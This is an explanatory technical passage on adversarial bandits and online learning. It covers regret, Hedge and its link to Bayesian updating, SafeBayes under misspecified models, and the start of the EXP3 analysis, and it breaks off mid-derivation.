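# Adversarial bandits, online convex optimization and infra-Bayesian decision rules

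## What does it mean to learn without a model of the world?

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies a learner making a sequence of decisions, with a loss and some information following each one. Its adversarial branch studies what the learner can guarantee when it knows nothing about how the losses arise. The learner has no probability distribution or prior over the losses, and no assurance that future losses will resemble past ones. Two of the main settings are the adversarial bandit problem, in which the learner picks from a finite list of actions and sees only the loss of the action it picked, and online convex optimization, in which it picks a point from a convex set and incurs a loss that is a convex function of that point.

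A Bayesian learner lists the environments it considers possible, weights them with a prior, and chooses whatever does best on average under those weights, so its guarantees are only as good as the prior. Adversarial guarantees can hold for every sequence of losses because they are weaker than a guarantee of small loss.

### The repeated game

The game lasts $T$ rounds and offers $K$ actions. In round $t$:

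1. The environment sets a loss $\ell_t(a)$ in $[0,1]$ for every action $a$.
2. The learner, who has not seen these losses, picks an action $a_t$, possibly by drawing it from a probability distribution $p_t$ over the actions.
3. The learner suffers the loss $\ell_t(a_t)$.
4. The learner observes either the losses of all $K$ actions (full information) or only the loss it suffered (bandit feedback).

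*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) illustrates full information with an investor who puts one dollar into one stock each morning and sees the prices of all stocks at the end of the day. Bandit feedback is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler facing a row of machines never finds out what the others would have paid. Similarly, a website that shows each visitor one advertisement doesn't learn how that visitor would have responded to the others. Under bandit feedback, the learner must sometimes try actions that look poor, because it has no other way to find out whether they still are.

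The game with $K$ actions and full information is a case of online convex optimization, because the distributions over the $K$ actions form a convex set and the expected loss of playing $p_t$, $\sum_a p_t(a)\,\ell_t(a)$, is linear in $p_t$ and therefore convex. This is why the two subjects share many tools. Much of the literature uses rewards instead of losses, where a reward is one minus a loss.

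### Where the losses come from

*Statistical Learning Theory and Sequential Prediction* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2012) compares learning problems by how the data arise, how one measures performance, and where the practitioner's prior knowledge enters. Theorists of the repeated game mostly make one of three assumptions about how the data arise.

Under the stochastic assumption, each action's loss in every round is an independent draw from a fixed probability distribution that the learner doesn't know. An action's past losses are therefore representative of its future ones. The learner is uncertain only about $K$ distributions, one per action, and for most purposes needs to know only their means.

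Under the Bayesian assumption, nature first draws the environment from a prior distribution that the learner knows, and the learner updates on what it sees. The prior often ranges over lists of $K$ loss distributions, but *Bandit Convex Optimization* (2015) puts it on the whole sequence of losses, so that losses in different rounds may depend on one another in any way.

The adversarial assumption keeps only the interval $[0,1]$. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, picture a rigged casino, whose owner sets the payout of every machine in every round as he likes. The "adversary" is simply whatever mechanism sets the losses. It may be a market or the weather and bear nobody any malice, but the guarantee has to hold even if it did. One consequence, which Orabona (2019) draws in *Online Learning*, is that the learner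 cannot rely on a statistical estimate of its opponent, since the opponent can change the data the moment the learner acts on the estimate. (Between a full prior and no assumption lie hypotheses that fix only a set of distributions for each action, the subject of Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024).)

Analyses that start from a set of hypotheses usually also assume realizability, which means that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. If this assumption fails, a Bayesian has a serious problem, because a hypothesis with zero prior weight keeps zero weight whatever the evidence.

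A simple case from Slivkins shows how much realizability can help. A committee of $K$ forecasters answers a yes-or-no question each round, and one of them never errs, though the learner does not know which. If the learner follows the majority of the forecasters that have not yet erred, each of its mistakes rules out at least half of them. It therefore makes at most $\log_2 K$ mistakes, or ten for a committee of 1,024, however long the game lasts. This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the questions and answers, as long as one forecaster is always right. Without such a forecaster, the argument fails once every member has erred, which usually happens early. Adversarial guarantees have to hold even then, so they treat the forecasters as actions to compete with, and none of them needs to be right, or even good.

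### Why regret and not loss

A learner's total loss is useless as a score when the sequence of losses is arbitrary. An adversary can set every loss to one in every round, and then every learner loses exactly $T$ over $T$ rounds. *Achieving Privacy in the Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit* (2017) makes the same point with gains that are always zero. Any sensible score therefore has to compare the learner with something that faced the same losses.

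The best action of each round, with total loss $\sum_t \min_a \ell_t(a)$, is too strong a competitor for any learner. Suppose the adversary knows the learner's rule but not its coin flips. After fixing the losses of the earlier rounds, it can compute the probability that the learner picks each action in round $t$. At least one action has probability $1/K$ or less; the adversary gives that one loss 0 and all the others loss 1. The learner's expected loss is then at least $1-1/K$ in every round, while the competitor's is 0. With ten actions, the learner's expected total loss exceeds the competitor's by at least $0.9\,T$ after $T$ rounds.

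The usual benchmark is therefore a single action, the same in every round, chosen with knowledge of all the losses. The regret of the learner is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_t)\;-\;\min_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a).$$

A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that its average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed action or falls below it. (Regret can be negative, since the learner may switch actions and the benchmark may not.)

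Orabona motivates comparing the learner with the best fixed action by starting from the stochastic case. If an opponent draws numbers independently from one distribution and the learner's loss is the squared error of its guesses, the best policy is to guess the mean every time, so it is natural to subtract the loss of the best constant guess from the learner's loss. Orabona then drops the assumption about the data and keeps the measure, while conceding that a constant is no longer obviously the right competitor for arbitrary sequences. The benchmark therefore still reflects an assumption of a stable world, although the environment no longer has to satisfy it. Kosoy calls the resulting goal "modest", and this modesty is why the theorems that rule out a learner good at everything do not apply to it.

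Low regret can be a modest achievement when it is measured against the best fixed action. If two actions alternate between losing 1 and losing 0, with one losing 1 whenever the other loses 0, each fixed action loses about $T/2$ over $T$ rounds. A learner that also loses $T/2$ has almost no regret, although it could have lost nothing by following this simple pattern.

The idea of regret comes from statistics and game theory. Savage proposed it in 1951 in a review of Abraham Wald's book on statistical decisions, though he disliked the word "regret", which by Orabona's account Milnor seems to have suggested. James Hannan, in 1957, and David Blackwell, in work that grew out of *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), found the first strategies for repeated games whose average regret goes to zero against any opponent. In Hannan's game the player knows the payoffs and sees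 the opponent's moves. In 1968 Baños treated the harder case where the player sees only its own payoff, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out is the adversarial bandit problem. Auer and colleagues rediscovered it in computer science in the 1990s and connected it to the stochastic literature by naming it the nonstochastic bandit problem. In 2003 Martin Zinkevich posed the problem for general convex losses, under the name online convex programming.

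### Averages, adversaries and priors

Once the learner or the environment randomizes, regret becomes a random quantity, and there are two ways to average it. The expected regret is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}_T]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\ell_t(a_t)-\min_a\sum_{t}\ell_t(a)\Big],$$

and the pseudo-regret is

$$\overline{\mathrm{Reg}}_T=\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\ell_t(a_t)-\sum_{t}\ell_t(a)\Big].$$

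Expected regret compares the learner with the action that was best on the losses that occurred. Pseudo-regret compares the learner with the action that is best on average, which someone who knew the distributions could identify in advance. Pseudo-regret is never larger than expected regret, because expected regret can use a different comparison action for each outcome.

Suppose there are two actions and every loss is the toss of a fair coin. Every learner has pseudo-regret zero, since both actions lose $T/2$ on average and so does any mixture of them. But one action will do better than the other by luck, which makes the expected regret about $\tfrac12\sqrt{T/\pi}$ for any learner, or 28 when $T$ is 10,000. This is why Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer pseudo-regret for stochastic problems. Good learners can keep it to the order of $\log T$, while luck alone can raise expected regret to the order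 of $\sqrt T$.

The choice between expected regret and pseudo-regret matters more with adversaries. An oblivious adversary fixes all the losses before the first round. An adaptive adversary may choose the losses of round $t$ after seeing the learner's actions in rounds 1 to $t-1$, but not the action in round $t$. If an oblivious adversary has fixed a particular sequence of losses, the best action is fixed too, so expected regret and pseudo-regret are equal. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) notes that a bound on pseudo-regret need not bound expected regret against an adaptive adversary.

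The gap between pseudo-regret and expected regret can grow linearly with the number of rounds $T$. In one example, the learner chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin in every round. Neither action loses anything in the first round, but the adversary sees which one the learner picks. In every later round, that action loses 1 and the other loses 0. Each action has an expected total loss of $(T-1)/2$, and so does the learner, so the pseudo-regret is zero. But in every run one of the actions never loses anything, so the expected regret is $(T-1)/2$. Small pseudo-regret can therefore be a very weak guarantee against an adaptive adversary. Expected regret also needs some caution, because it evaluates the fixed action on losses that the adversary chose in response to the learner's play.

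Two more quantities describe how hard a game is, or how well a learner copes with it, over many possible sequences. Minimax regret is the smallest expected regret that a learner can guarantee against every loss sequence:

$$\inf_{\text{learner}}\;\sup_{\ell_1,\dots,\ell_T}\;\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}_T].$$

Bayesian regret replaces the supremum with an average over environments or loss sequences drawn from a prior, as well as over the learner's own randomness. An average cannot exceed the supremum, so a worst-case regret bound also bounds Bayesian regret under every prior. The converse fails because a learner can have very low Bayesian regret under one prior and still perform very badly on sequences that are improbable under that prior.

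A minimax guarantee can still depend on assumptions about the world. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) takes the worst case over a class of models that the learner knows, and assumes that the class contains the true model (realizability). In the adversarial game, the worst case is over all sequences of losses in $[0,1]$, so the only assumption that could be wrong is that the losses lie in this interval.

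### Why the learner has to randomize

A guarantee that holds for every sequence of losses also holds when the losses are drawn from fixed distributions, but the converse is false. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) observes that a learner with excellent regret in the stochastic game may do very badly against an adversary, often simply because it is deterministic.

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions by a deterministic rule, so the past fixes its next action. An adversary that knows the rule can compute the learner's first action and assign it loss 1 and the other action loss 0. The adversary then knows what the learner has seen, so it can compute the next action and do the same in every round. If the rule is "start with action 1 and switch after every loss", the learner plays 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, and the adversary assigns loss 1 to action 1 in odd rounds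 and to action 2 in even rounds. Over $T$ rounds, the learner's total loss is $T$. Exactly one action has loss 1 in each round, so the two actions' total losses add up to $T$ and the better action's total is at most $T/2$. The regret is therefore at least $T/2$ for any deterministic rule, under both full information and bandit feedback.

Because the learner is deterministic, the adversary in this argument can simulate the whole game and write down the losses beforehand. Even an oblivious adversary, which cannot react to the learner's choices, can therefore defeat it. Slivkins notes that with $K$ actions, the adversary can make the learner lose all $T$ rounds while the best action loses at most $T/K$, so the regret is at least $T(1-1/K)$. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* calls this Cover's impossibility result.

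Randomization prevents the adversary from knowing the learner's action in advance. The adversary may know $p_t$ exactly, but it has to set the losses before the learner draws an action. In a single round with two actions, a deterministic learner has worst-case regret 1, while a learner that tosses a fair coin has expected regret 1/2. But if the learner keeps tossing the coin for all $T$ rounds, and action 1 always loses while action 2 never does, its expected regret is again $T/2$. The learner therefore has to shift probability towards actions that have done well, and to do so gradually enough that the adversary cannot exploit the shift.

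Worst-case learning does not always require randomness. In Orabona's guessing game, the learner names a number in $[0,1]$, and its loss is the squared distance to the opponent's number. A deterministic learner can keep its regret below $4+4\ln T$ in this game, even if the opponent chooses after hearing the guess. This is possible because the learner can adjust its guess slightly after each round, which changes its loss only slightly. A learner with two actions has no intermediate action to choose, but it can make similarly gradual changes by choosing at random and adjusting the probabilities.

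A learner that randomizes can achieve sublinear regret, and giving up the model weakens its guarantee surprisingly little. Kosoy reports that in the bandit game with $K$ actions, the best regret guarantee against an adversary is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, the same order as the best uniform guarantee when each action's losses come from a fixed distribution.

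## How do exponential weights compare with Bayesian updating?

Exponential weights, often called Hedge, is the standard algorithm for shifting probability towards actions that have done well. The learner keeps a weight for each action and shrinks it whenever the action loses, much as a Bayesian lowers the probability of a hypothesis that predicted badly. The two procedures are identical for log loss. For most other losses, the learner has to react to evidence more weakly than Bayes' rule prescribes. Statisticians have found that weakening the update in this way can also help Bayesian inference when all of its models are wrong.

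### The algorithm and its guarantee

With full information, the learner starts from a prior $\pi$, a probability distribution over the $K$ actions, and sets $w_1(a)=\pi(a)$. In round $t$:

1. The learner adds up the weights to get $W_t=\sum_a w_t(a)$ and picks action $a$ with probability $p_t(a)=w_t(a)/W_t$.
2. It sees the losses $\ell_t(a)$ of all the actions.
3. It multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(a)}$ to get $w_{t+1}(a)$.

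The learning rate $\eta>0$ sets how strongly the learner reacts to a loss. Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.043 and that two actions have equal priors, but the first action's total loss is 100 higher than the second's. The learner is then about 74 times less likely to pick the first action, and one further unit of loss changes that ratio by only about 4%.

The proof of the regret bound follows the total weight $W_t$, which starts at 1. In each round it shrinks by the factor

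$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\sum_a p_t(a)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(a)}\;\le\;\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_a p_t(a)\,\ell_t(a)+\frac{\eta^2}{8}\Big).$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, which holds for any random quantity between 0 and 1. Write $\hat L$ for the learner's expected total loss, $\sum_t\sum_a p_t(a)\,\ell_t(a)$, and $L(a)$ for the total loss of action $a$. Multiplying the factors for all $T$ rounds and taking logarithms gives

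$$\ln W_{T+1}\;\le\;-\eta\hat L+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}.$$

The total weight is also at least as large as the weight of any single action, so

$$\ln W_{T+1}\;\ge\;\ln\pi(a)-\eta L(a).$$

Putting the two together and dividing by $\eta$ gives, for every action $a$,

$$\hat L-L(a)\;\le\;\frac{\ln(1/\pi(a))}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

Heavy losses for the learner reduce the total weight, but a good action keeps it from falling far, so the learner cannot lose much more than a good action does. The argument assumes only that losses lie in $[0,1]$ and applies to whatever sequence of losses occurs in a run, so it bounds expected regret even against an adaptive adversary.

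With a uniform prior the bound is $(\ln K)/\eta+\eta T/8$. A small $\eta$ makes the first term large because the learner is slow to leave bad actions, and a large $\eta$ makes the second term large because an adversary can exploit the learner's quick reactions. The two terms are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{8(\ln K)/T}$, which minimizes their sum and gives

$$\hat L-\min_a L(a)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{2}}.$$

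For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the best $\eta$ is about 0.043 and the bound is about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round. With $\eta=1$ the bound would be 1,252, and with $\eta=0.001$ it would be 2,304. The number of actions matters much less, since a million actions would raise the bound only to 263. If $T$ is unknown in advance, the learner can restart with a new $\eta$ each time the number of rounds doubles, which multiplies the bound by at most about 3.4.

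### With logarithmic loss, the weights are the posterior

We now replace the actions with $K$ models, each of which gives a probability for every possible next outcome. If model $i$ gave probability $q_i(x_t)$ to the outcome $x_t$ that occurred, its logarithmic loss (log loss) is $-\ln q_i(x_t)$. The log loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 1/2, and 4.6 for 1%.

Set $\eta=1$. The factor $e^{-\eta\ell}$ is then just $q_i(x_t)$, so after $T$ rounds the weight of model $i$ is

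$$w_{T+1}(i)=\pi(i)\prod_{t=1}^{T}q_i(x_t).$$

This weight is the model's prior probability times the likelihood of the data. Dividing it by the total weight gives the exact Bayesian posterior on every sequence.

The one remaining difference is how the learner uses the weights. Hedge draws one action at random, while a Bayesian forecaster averages the models' forecasts and gives outcome $x$ the probability $\sum_i p_t(i)\,q_i(x)$. The loss of this mixture in round $t$ is

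$$-\ln\sum_i p_t(i)\,q_i(x_t)=-\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t},$$

and summing over all rounds gives exactly $-\ln W_{T+1}$. There is no need for Hoeffding's lemma, so the term $\eta T/8$ disappears. The total weight is still at least the weight of model $i$, and therefore

$$\text{log loss of the mixture}\;\le\;\text{log loss of model }i+\ln\frac{1}{\pi(i)}.$$

With ten equally weighted models, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the best model by at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3, however many outcomes there are. The derivation doesn't assume that one of the models is true, so Bayesian forecasters who care about log loss already have a worst-case guarantee. *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* (Ryabko, 2019) uses the same step for expected losses.

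The guarantee is only relative to the best model. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and the only two models give heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Each model loses about 0.92 per toss on average, compared with 0.69 for a forecaster who knows that the coin is fair. The mixture's total loss stays within 0.69 of the better model's, but the mixture may keep losing about 0.92 per toss forever.

### Why other losses need a smaller learning rate

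The argument for log loss worked because there was a single forecast, the mixture, whose loss was $-\ln\sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{-\ell_t(i)}$. Vladimir Vovk worked out in the 1990s which other losses allow this. Reid, Frongillo and Williamson (2014), in *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating*, state the condition as follows. A loss is $\eta$-mixable if, for all weights $\mu(i)$ and all forecasts $q_i$ by the experts, the learner can find one forecast $q$ such that for every outcome $x$

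$$\ell_x(q)\;\le\;-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_i\mu(i)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_x(q_i)}.$$

The right-hand side is never larger than the experts' weighted average loss, and it is smaller whenever their losses differ. Mixability therefore requires a single forecast whose loss is below the average by at least this difference, whatever the outcome. Vovk's aggregating algorithm makes such a forecast in every round, and summing over rounds as before bounds its regret by $(\ln K)/\eta$, which does not grow with $T$. Vovk also proved that a constant bound is possible only for mixable losses.

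*Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* (2018) calls the largest $\eta$ that satisfies the condition the loss's mixability constant. The constant is 1 for log loss and 2 for the squared error of a probability forecast about a yes-or-no event. With squared error, the learner can therefore keep its total loss within about 1.15 of that of the best of ten forecasters, over any number of rounds.

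Choosing among actions with arbitrary losses in $[0,1]$ is not mixable for any $\eta$. To see why, take two actions with equal weights and suppose that one of them will lose 1 and the other 0. The learner's forecast is now its probability of picking each action, and its expected loss is the probability it gives to the action that loses. Whichever action that is, the right-hand side of the condition is

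$$-\frac1\eta\ln\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{2}\;\approx\;\frac12-\frac{\eta}{8}.$$

The learner would need to give both actions a probability below 1/2, which is impossible. The best it can do is give each action probability 1/2, which misses the target by just under $\eta/8$.

This shortfall produces the term $\eta T/8$ in Hedge's bound. It can occur in every round, so the learner needs a small $\eta$ to limit the total. But a smaller $\eta$ increases the other term, $(\ln K)/\eta$, and the best choice of $\eta$ gives a bound that grows as $\sqrt T$. No algorithm can avoid this growth. If the losses of two actions are independent fair coin tosses, one action will usually finish ahead by luck, which gives every learner an expected regret of order $\sqrt T$, about half of Hedge's bound for two actions.

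### When every model is wrong

The log-loss guarantee covers the forecasts of the Bayesian mixture, but people often use the posterior to find the best model or to predict well by some other measure. For these purposes, the posterior can mislead badly if the set of models is misspecified, meaning that none of them is true.

The example of a fair coin with two models, which give heads probability 0.2 and 0.8, comes from *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014). Each head multiplies the odds for the 0.8 model by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by more than 100 with probability about 0.32. When they do, the posterior odds favour one model by more than $2^{200}$ to one, although the two are equally bad. A Bayesian who took these odds at face value would be nearly certain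 of that model only because of chance.

The main experiment, which Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) published in a shorter paper under the same title, uses linear regression to predict a number $Y$ from up to 50 other numbers, the covariates. Each model treats $Y$ as a weighted sum of the first $k$ covariates plus Gaussian noise with constant variance. The prior covers every $k$ from 0 to 50 and favours smaller values.

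In the simulated data, $Y$ is 0.1 times the sum of the first four covariates, plus noise. A fair coin decides whether each data point is ordinary, with noise of variance 1/20, or "easy", with all the covariates and $Y$ exactly zero. The models are wrong only in assuming equal noise everywhere. One of them still has the right four coefficients, and it makes the best possible predictions of $Y$. The easy points look harmless because they lie exactly where this model predicts.

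Ordinary Bayesian inference nevertheless did very badly. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more covariates. Over the first 100 data points, its average expected squared error was about three times the best achievable. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data to do so when there were 100 covariates to choose from. When the noise really was equal everywhere, ordinary inference did very well with either number of covariates.

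The log-loss guarantee held in these experiments, and the Bayesian mixture had a better log loss than any single model. Its forecasts were unusually confident at the easy points, and it gained more there than it lost by predicting badly elsewhere. For a single linear model, a near-optimal expected log loss implies a near-optimal squared error. But the mixture behaved like none of the individual models, so its good log loss did not imply a near-optimal squared error.

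Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. If a Bayesian's prior and models are right, the probability that the mixture beats a model drawn from the prior by at least $k$ units of log loss is at most $e^{-k}$. In one run, after about 90 data points, an event had occurred whose probability under this bound is below $e^{-30}$, or less than one in ten trillion.

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1:

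$$\pi_\eta(i\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\propto\;\pi(i)\prod_{t=1}^{n}q_i(x_t)^{\eta}.$$

Exponential weights for log loss with a learning rate $\eta$ below 1 give what statisticians call a generalized or power posterior. SafeBayes chooses $\eta$ from the data by trying a grid of values from 1 down to $2^{-8}$. For each value, it computes the expected log loss of a forecaster who draws one model from the power posterior before each data point, and it keeps the value with the smallest total over the data. This total is the expected loss of Hedge, not the loss of a Bayesian mixture. A forecaster who draws a single model cannot benefit from hypercompression, because no single model has a lower expected log loss than the best one.

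On most of the 30 runs, SafeBayes chose an $\eta$ near 0.4. It needed about twice as much data as with correct models, which is the best one could hope for when half the data points carry almost no information. With correct models, it was only slightly worse than ordinary inference. Choosing $\eta$ in a Bayesian way did not work because the Bayesian criterion is the log loss of the mixture, which favors hypercompression and so selects values near 1.

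There is a neat explanation of why a smaller learning rate helps. Let $f^*$ be the true density of the data, $f_i$ the density that model $i$ gives to the quantity it predicts, and $f_{\text{best}}$ the one with the lowest expected log loss. Now replace each model with

$$f^*\cdot\left(\frac{f_i}{f_{\text{best}}}\right)^{\eta}.$$

If $\eta$ is small enough, each of these has a total probability of at most 1, so it is a valid hypothesis once we assign any missing probability to an outcome that never occurs. The hypothesis built from the best model is now the true distribution. When a Bayesian updates on these hypotheses, the factors $f^*$ and $f_{\text{best}}$ are the same for every model and cancel, which leaves exactly the power posterior. A small enough learning rate therefore restores realizability, and the usual theorems for correct models apply again. However, learning slows down by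 a factor of about $1/\eta$, or 2.5 when $\eta$ is 0.4.

The experiments do not prove that ordinary inference would fail forever with infinitely many covariates, though an earlier proof by Grünwald and Langford covers a more artificial problem. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their example to be "evil". Misspecification is harmless in this respect if the set of models is convex, meaning that every mixture of models is in the set, because the Bayesian mixture is then one of the models. In the supplementary material to their 2017 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that a smaller learning rate cannot solve every problem that misspecification causes.

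### What later work found

Later results support the basic finding but suggest that adjusting the learning rate is a less general remedy than it first appeared. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) extends the theory to a wider family of regression models. For suitable values of $\eta$ other than 1, the power posterior concentrates around the best available model even if the noise is badly misspecified, provided extreme values are rare enough. The paper also gives real-data examples in which this approach substantially outperforms ordinary Bayesian inference, so the problem also occurs outside simulations designed to produce it.

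*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that once the posterior has concentrated around one model, every $\eta$ in a fixed range gives almost the same predictions, whether or not the models are correct. In one simulation, $\eta$ varied from 0.01 to 100, and the quality of the predictions was essentially flat over a wide range. This is compatible with the failure in the regression experiments, which occurs while the posterior is still spread over many bad models. A smaller learning rate can prevent or shorten that phase, but it cannot improve on the best model once the posterior has concentrated around it.

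Researchers also disagree about how to choose the learning rate $\eta$, partly because their methods serve different goals, as *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) points out. SafeBayes is designed to predict well, while other methods are designed to give calibrated intervals, so that a 95% interval contains the best parameter value about 95% of the time. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) gives a formula for calibrated intervals. With a single parameter, $\eta$ is the average curvature of the loss divided by the variance of its slope, both taken at the best parameter value.

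For example, suppose a model for estimating a mean assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. The curvature is 1 and the variance of the slope is 4, so the formula gives $\eta=1/4$. With $n$ data points, the posterior variance is then $4/n$, which is the true variance of the sample mean, instead of the overconfident $1/n$. If the model is correct, the formula gives $\eta=1$, which is ordinary Bayesian inference. Onizuka also reports that Wu and Martin (2023) compared several ways of choosing the learning rate, and that none handled severe misspecification in every case.

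Hedge's learning rate shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ because it has to be safe against every sequence of losses. Grünwald and van Ommen describe SafeBayes as a search for a larger rate when the data show that the situation is not the worst case.

### The prior as a belief and as a budget

In the Bayesian reading, $\pi(i)$ is the probability that model $i$ is true, and the probabilities sum to 1 because exactly one model is. This reading makes little sense if everyone knows that all the models are wrong. It makes even less sense for Hedge, whose prior is over actions, since an action is neither true nor false. (A prior over whole sequences of losses, such as the one that is hardest for every learner, is a different object again.)

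The regret bound suggests another reading. The learner's extra loss relative to option $i$ depends on the prior only through $\ln(1/\pi(i))$, so choosing a prior amounts to deciding how much regret to accept against each option. Reid and colleagues describe this term as the price of the distance between the learner's initial guess and the expert that turns out to be best. (The same distance from the prior is what the learner trades off against past losses if one derives the algorithm as an optimization problem.)

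The prior weights must sum to 1, so a larger weight on one action leaves less for the others. For Hedge with ten actions, 10,000 rounds and $\eta=0.043$, a uniform prior gives a regret bound of 107 against every action. Giving one favourite a weight of 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each lowers the bound against the favourite to 56 and raises the bound against each of the others to 161. This choice need not reflect any belief about the favourite. It may reflect only a stronger preference for low regret against that action.

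The budget reading also explains the coin example. Posterior odds of $2^{200}$ to one accurately record how the two models have scored so far, and forecasting well under log loss requires only that record. The same odds would be absurd as a belief about two equally bad models.

A prior weight of zero is as dangerous in the budget reading as in the Bayesian one, because it makes the regret bound against that option infinite. This matters when there are uncountably many hypotheses, since a prior can give positive weight to only countably many of them. Ryabko proves that for some infinite sets of models, every Bayesian mixture has regret that grows linearly with the number of rounds when the data can be arbitrary, although some other forecaster achieves sublinear regret. If the data come from a model in the set, then for any forecaster there is a Bayesian mixture whose expected log loss after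 $n$ outcomes exceeds that forecaster's by at most about $8\log n$, whichever model is true.

Ryabko concludes that it is better to make the set of models large enough to contain the truth, even if no forecaster can then learn to predict perfectly. If some aspect of the data is completely unknown, the set can include every possible sequence for that aspect.

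## How does EXP3 learn from one loss per round?

Hedge shrinks each action's weight according to that action's loss, so it needs all $K$ losses every round. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a sender who picks one of several routes through a communication network for each packet and observes only that route's loss. The paper's algorithm, EXP3 (short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation"), estimates the missing losses and runs exponential weights on the estimates.

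### Estimating the missing losses

If the learner recorded a loss of zero for every action it didn't choose, an action would look worse the more often the learner picked it. Suppose action 1 always loses 0.5 and action 2 always loses 1, and the learner picks action 1 in 90% of rounds and action 2 in the other 10%. The recorded losses would average 0.45 per round for action 1 and 0.1 for action 2, so the worse action would look better.

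EXP3 corrects for this by dividing the observed loss by the probability with which the learner picked the action:

$$\hat\ell_t(a)=\begin{cases}\ell_t(a)/p_t(a) & \text{if } a=a_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the importance-weighted estimate. Pollsters make the same correction when they give extra weight to answers from underrepresented groups. In the example, action 2 gets an estimate of 10 in one round out of ten and 0 in the rest, which averages to its true loss of 1. The learner can always compute the estimate because it chose the probabilities $p_t$ itself.

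The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over the learner's draw in round $t$ equals the true loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\hat\ell_t(a)\big]=p_t(a)\cdot\frac{\ell_t(a)}{p_t(a)}+\big(1-p_t(a)\big)\cdot 0=\ell_t(a).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over that single draw, with everything earlier held fixed. The identity holds for every action with positive probability and for any losses, since the adversary sets them before the draw.

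An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. Its second moment, the average of its square, is

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\hat\ell_t(a)^2\big]=p_t(a)\cdot\frac{\ell_t(a)^2}{p_t(a)^2}=\frac{\ell_t(a)^2}{p_t(a)}.$$

For an action that loses 1 and has probability 0.01, the estimate is 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, so its second moment is 100. But the noisiest estimates belong to the actions that the learner seldom picks. If we weight each action's second moment by its probability, the probabilities cancel:

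$$\sum_a p_t(a)\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\hat\ell_t(a)^2\big]=\sum_a \ell_t(a)^2\le K.$$

The regret bound for EXP3 rests on this cancellation.

### The algorithm, with three rounds by hand

The version for losses, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse, starts with weights $w_1(a)=1/K$ and has a learning rate $\eta>0$. In round $t$:

1. The learner computes $p_t(a)=w_t(a)/W_t$, where $W_t=\sum_b w_t(b)$, and draws its action $a_t$ from $p_t$.
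2. It suffers and observes $\ell_t(a_t)$.
3. It sets $\hat\ell_t(a_t)=\ell_t(a_t)/p_t(a_t)$, and $\hat\ell_t(a)=0$ for every other action.
4. It multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta\,\hat\ell_t(a)}$ to get $w_{t+1}(a)$.

Only the chosen action's weight changes, though the probabilities of the others rise when it shrinks.

Suppose there are two actions, where action 1 always has a loss of 1 and action 2 always has a loss of 0.5. We set $\eta=0.5$, which is far too large for a long game but makes the changes easy to see. The learner happens to draw action 1, then action 2, then action 1 again.

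| Round | Probabilities of actions 1 and 2 | Action drawn | Observed loss | Estimated loss of that action | Probabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1/0.50 = 2.00 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.27, 0.73 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5/0.73 = 0.68 | 0.34, 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.34, 0.66 | 1 | 1 | 1/0.34 = 2.93 | 0.11, 0.89 |

A loss of 1 adds more to the estimated total in round 3 than in round 1, because the learner was less likely to observe it. After three rounds the estimated totals are 4.93 and 0.68, while the true totals are 3 and 1.5. The estimates match the true totals only on average over the learner's random draws. If the learner had drawn action 2 in round 1, the estimates after that round would have been 0 and 1, and the learner would have raised the probability of action 1, the worse action, to 0.62.

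### The bound on expected regret

As in the proof for Hedge, we follow the total weight $W_t$, which starts at 1. The estimates can be far larger than 1, so Hoeffding's lemma no longer gives a useful bound. Its place is taken by the inequality $e^{-x}\le 1-x+x^2/2$, which holds for every $x\ge 0$, however large. It gives

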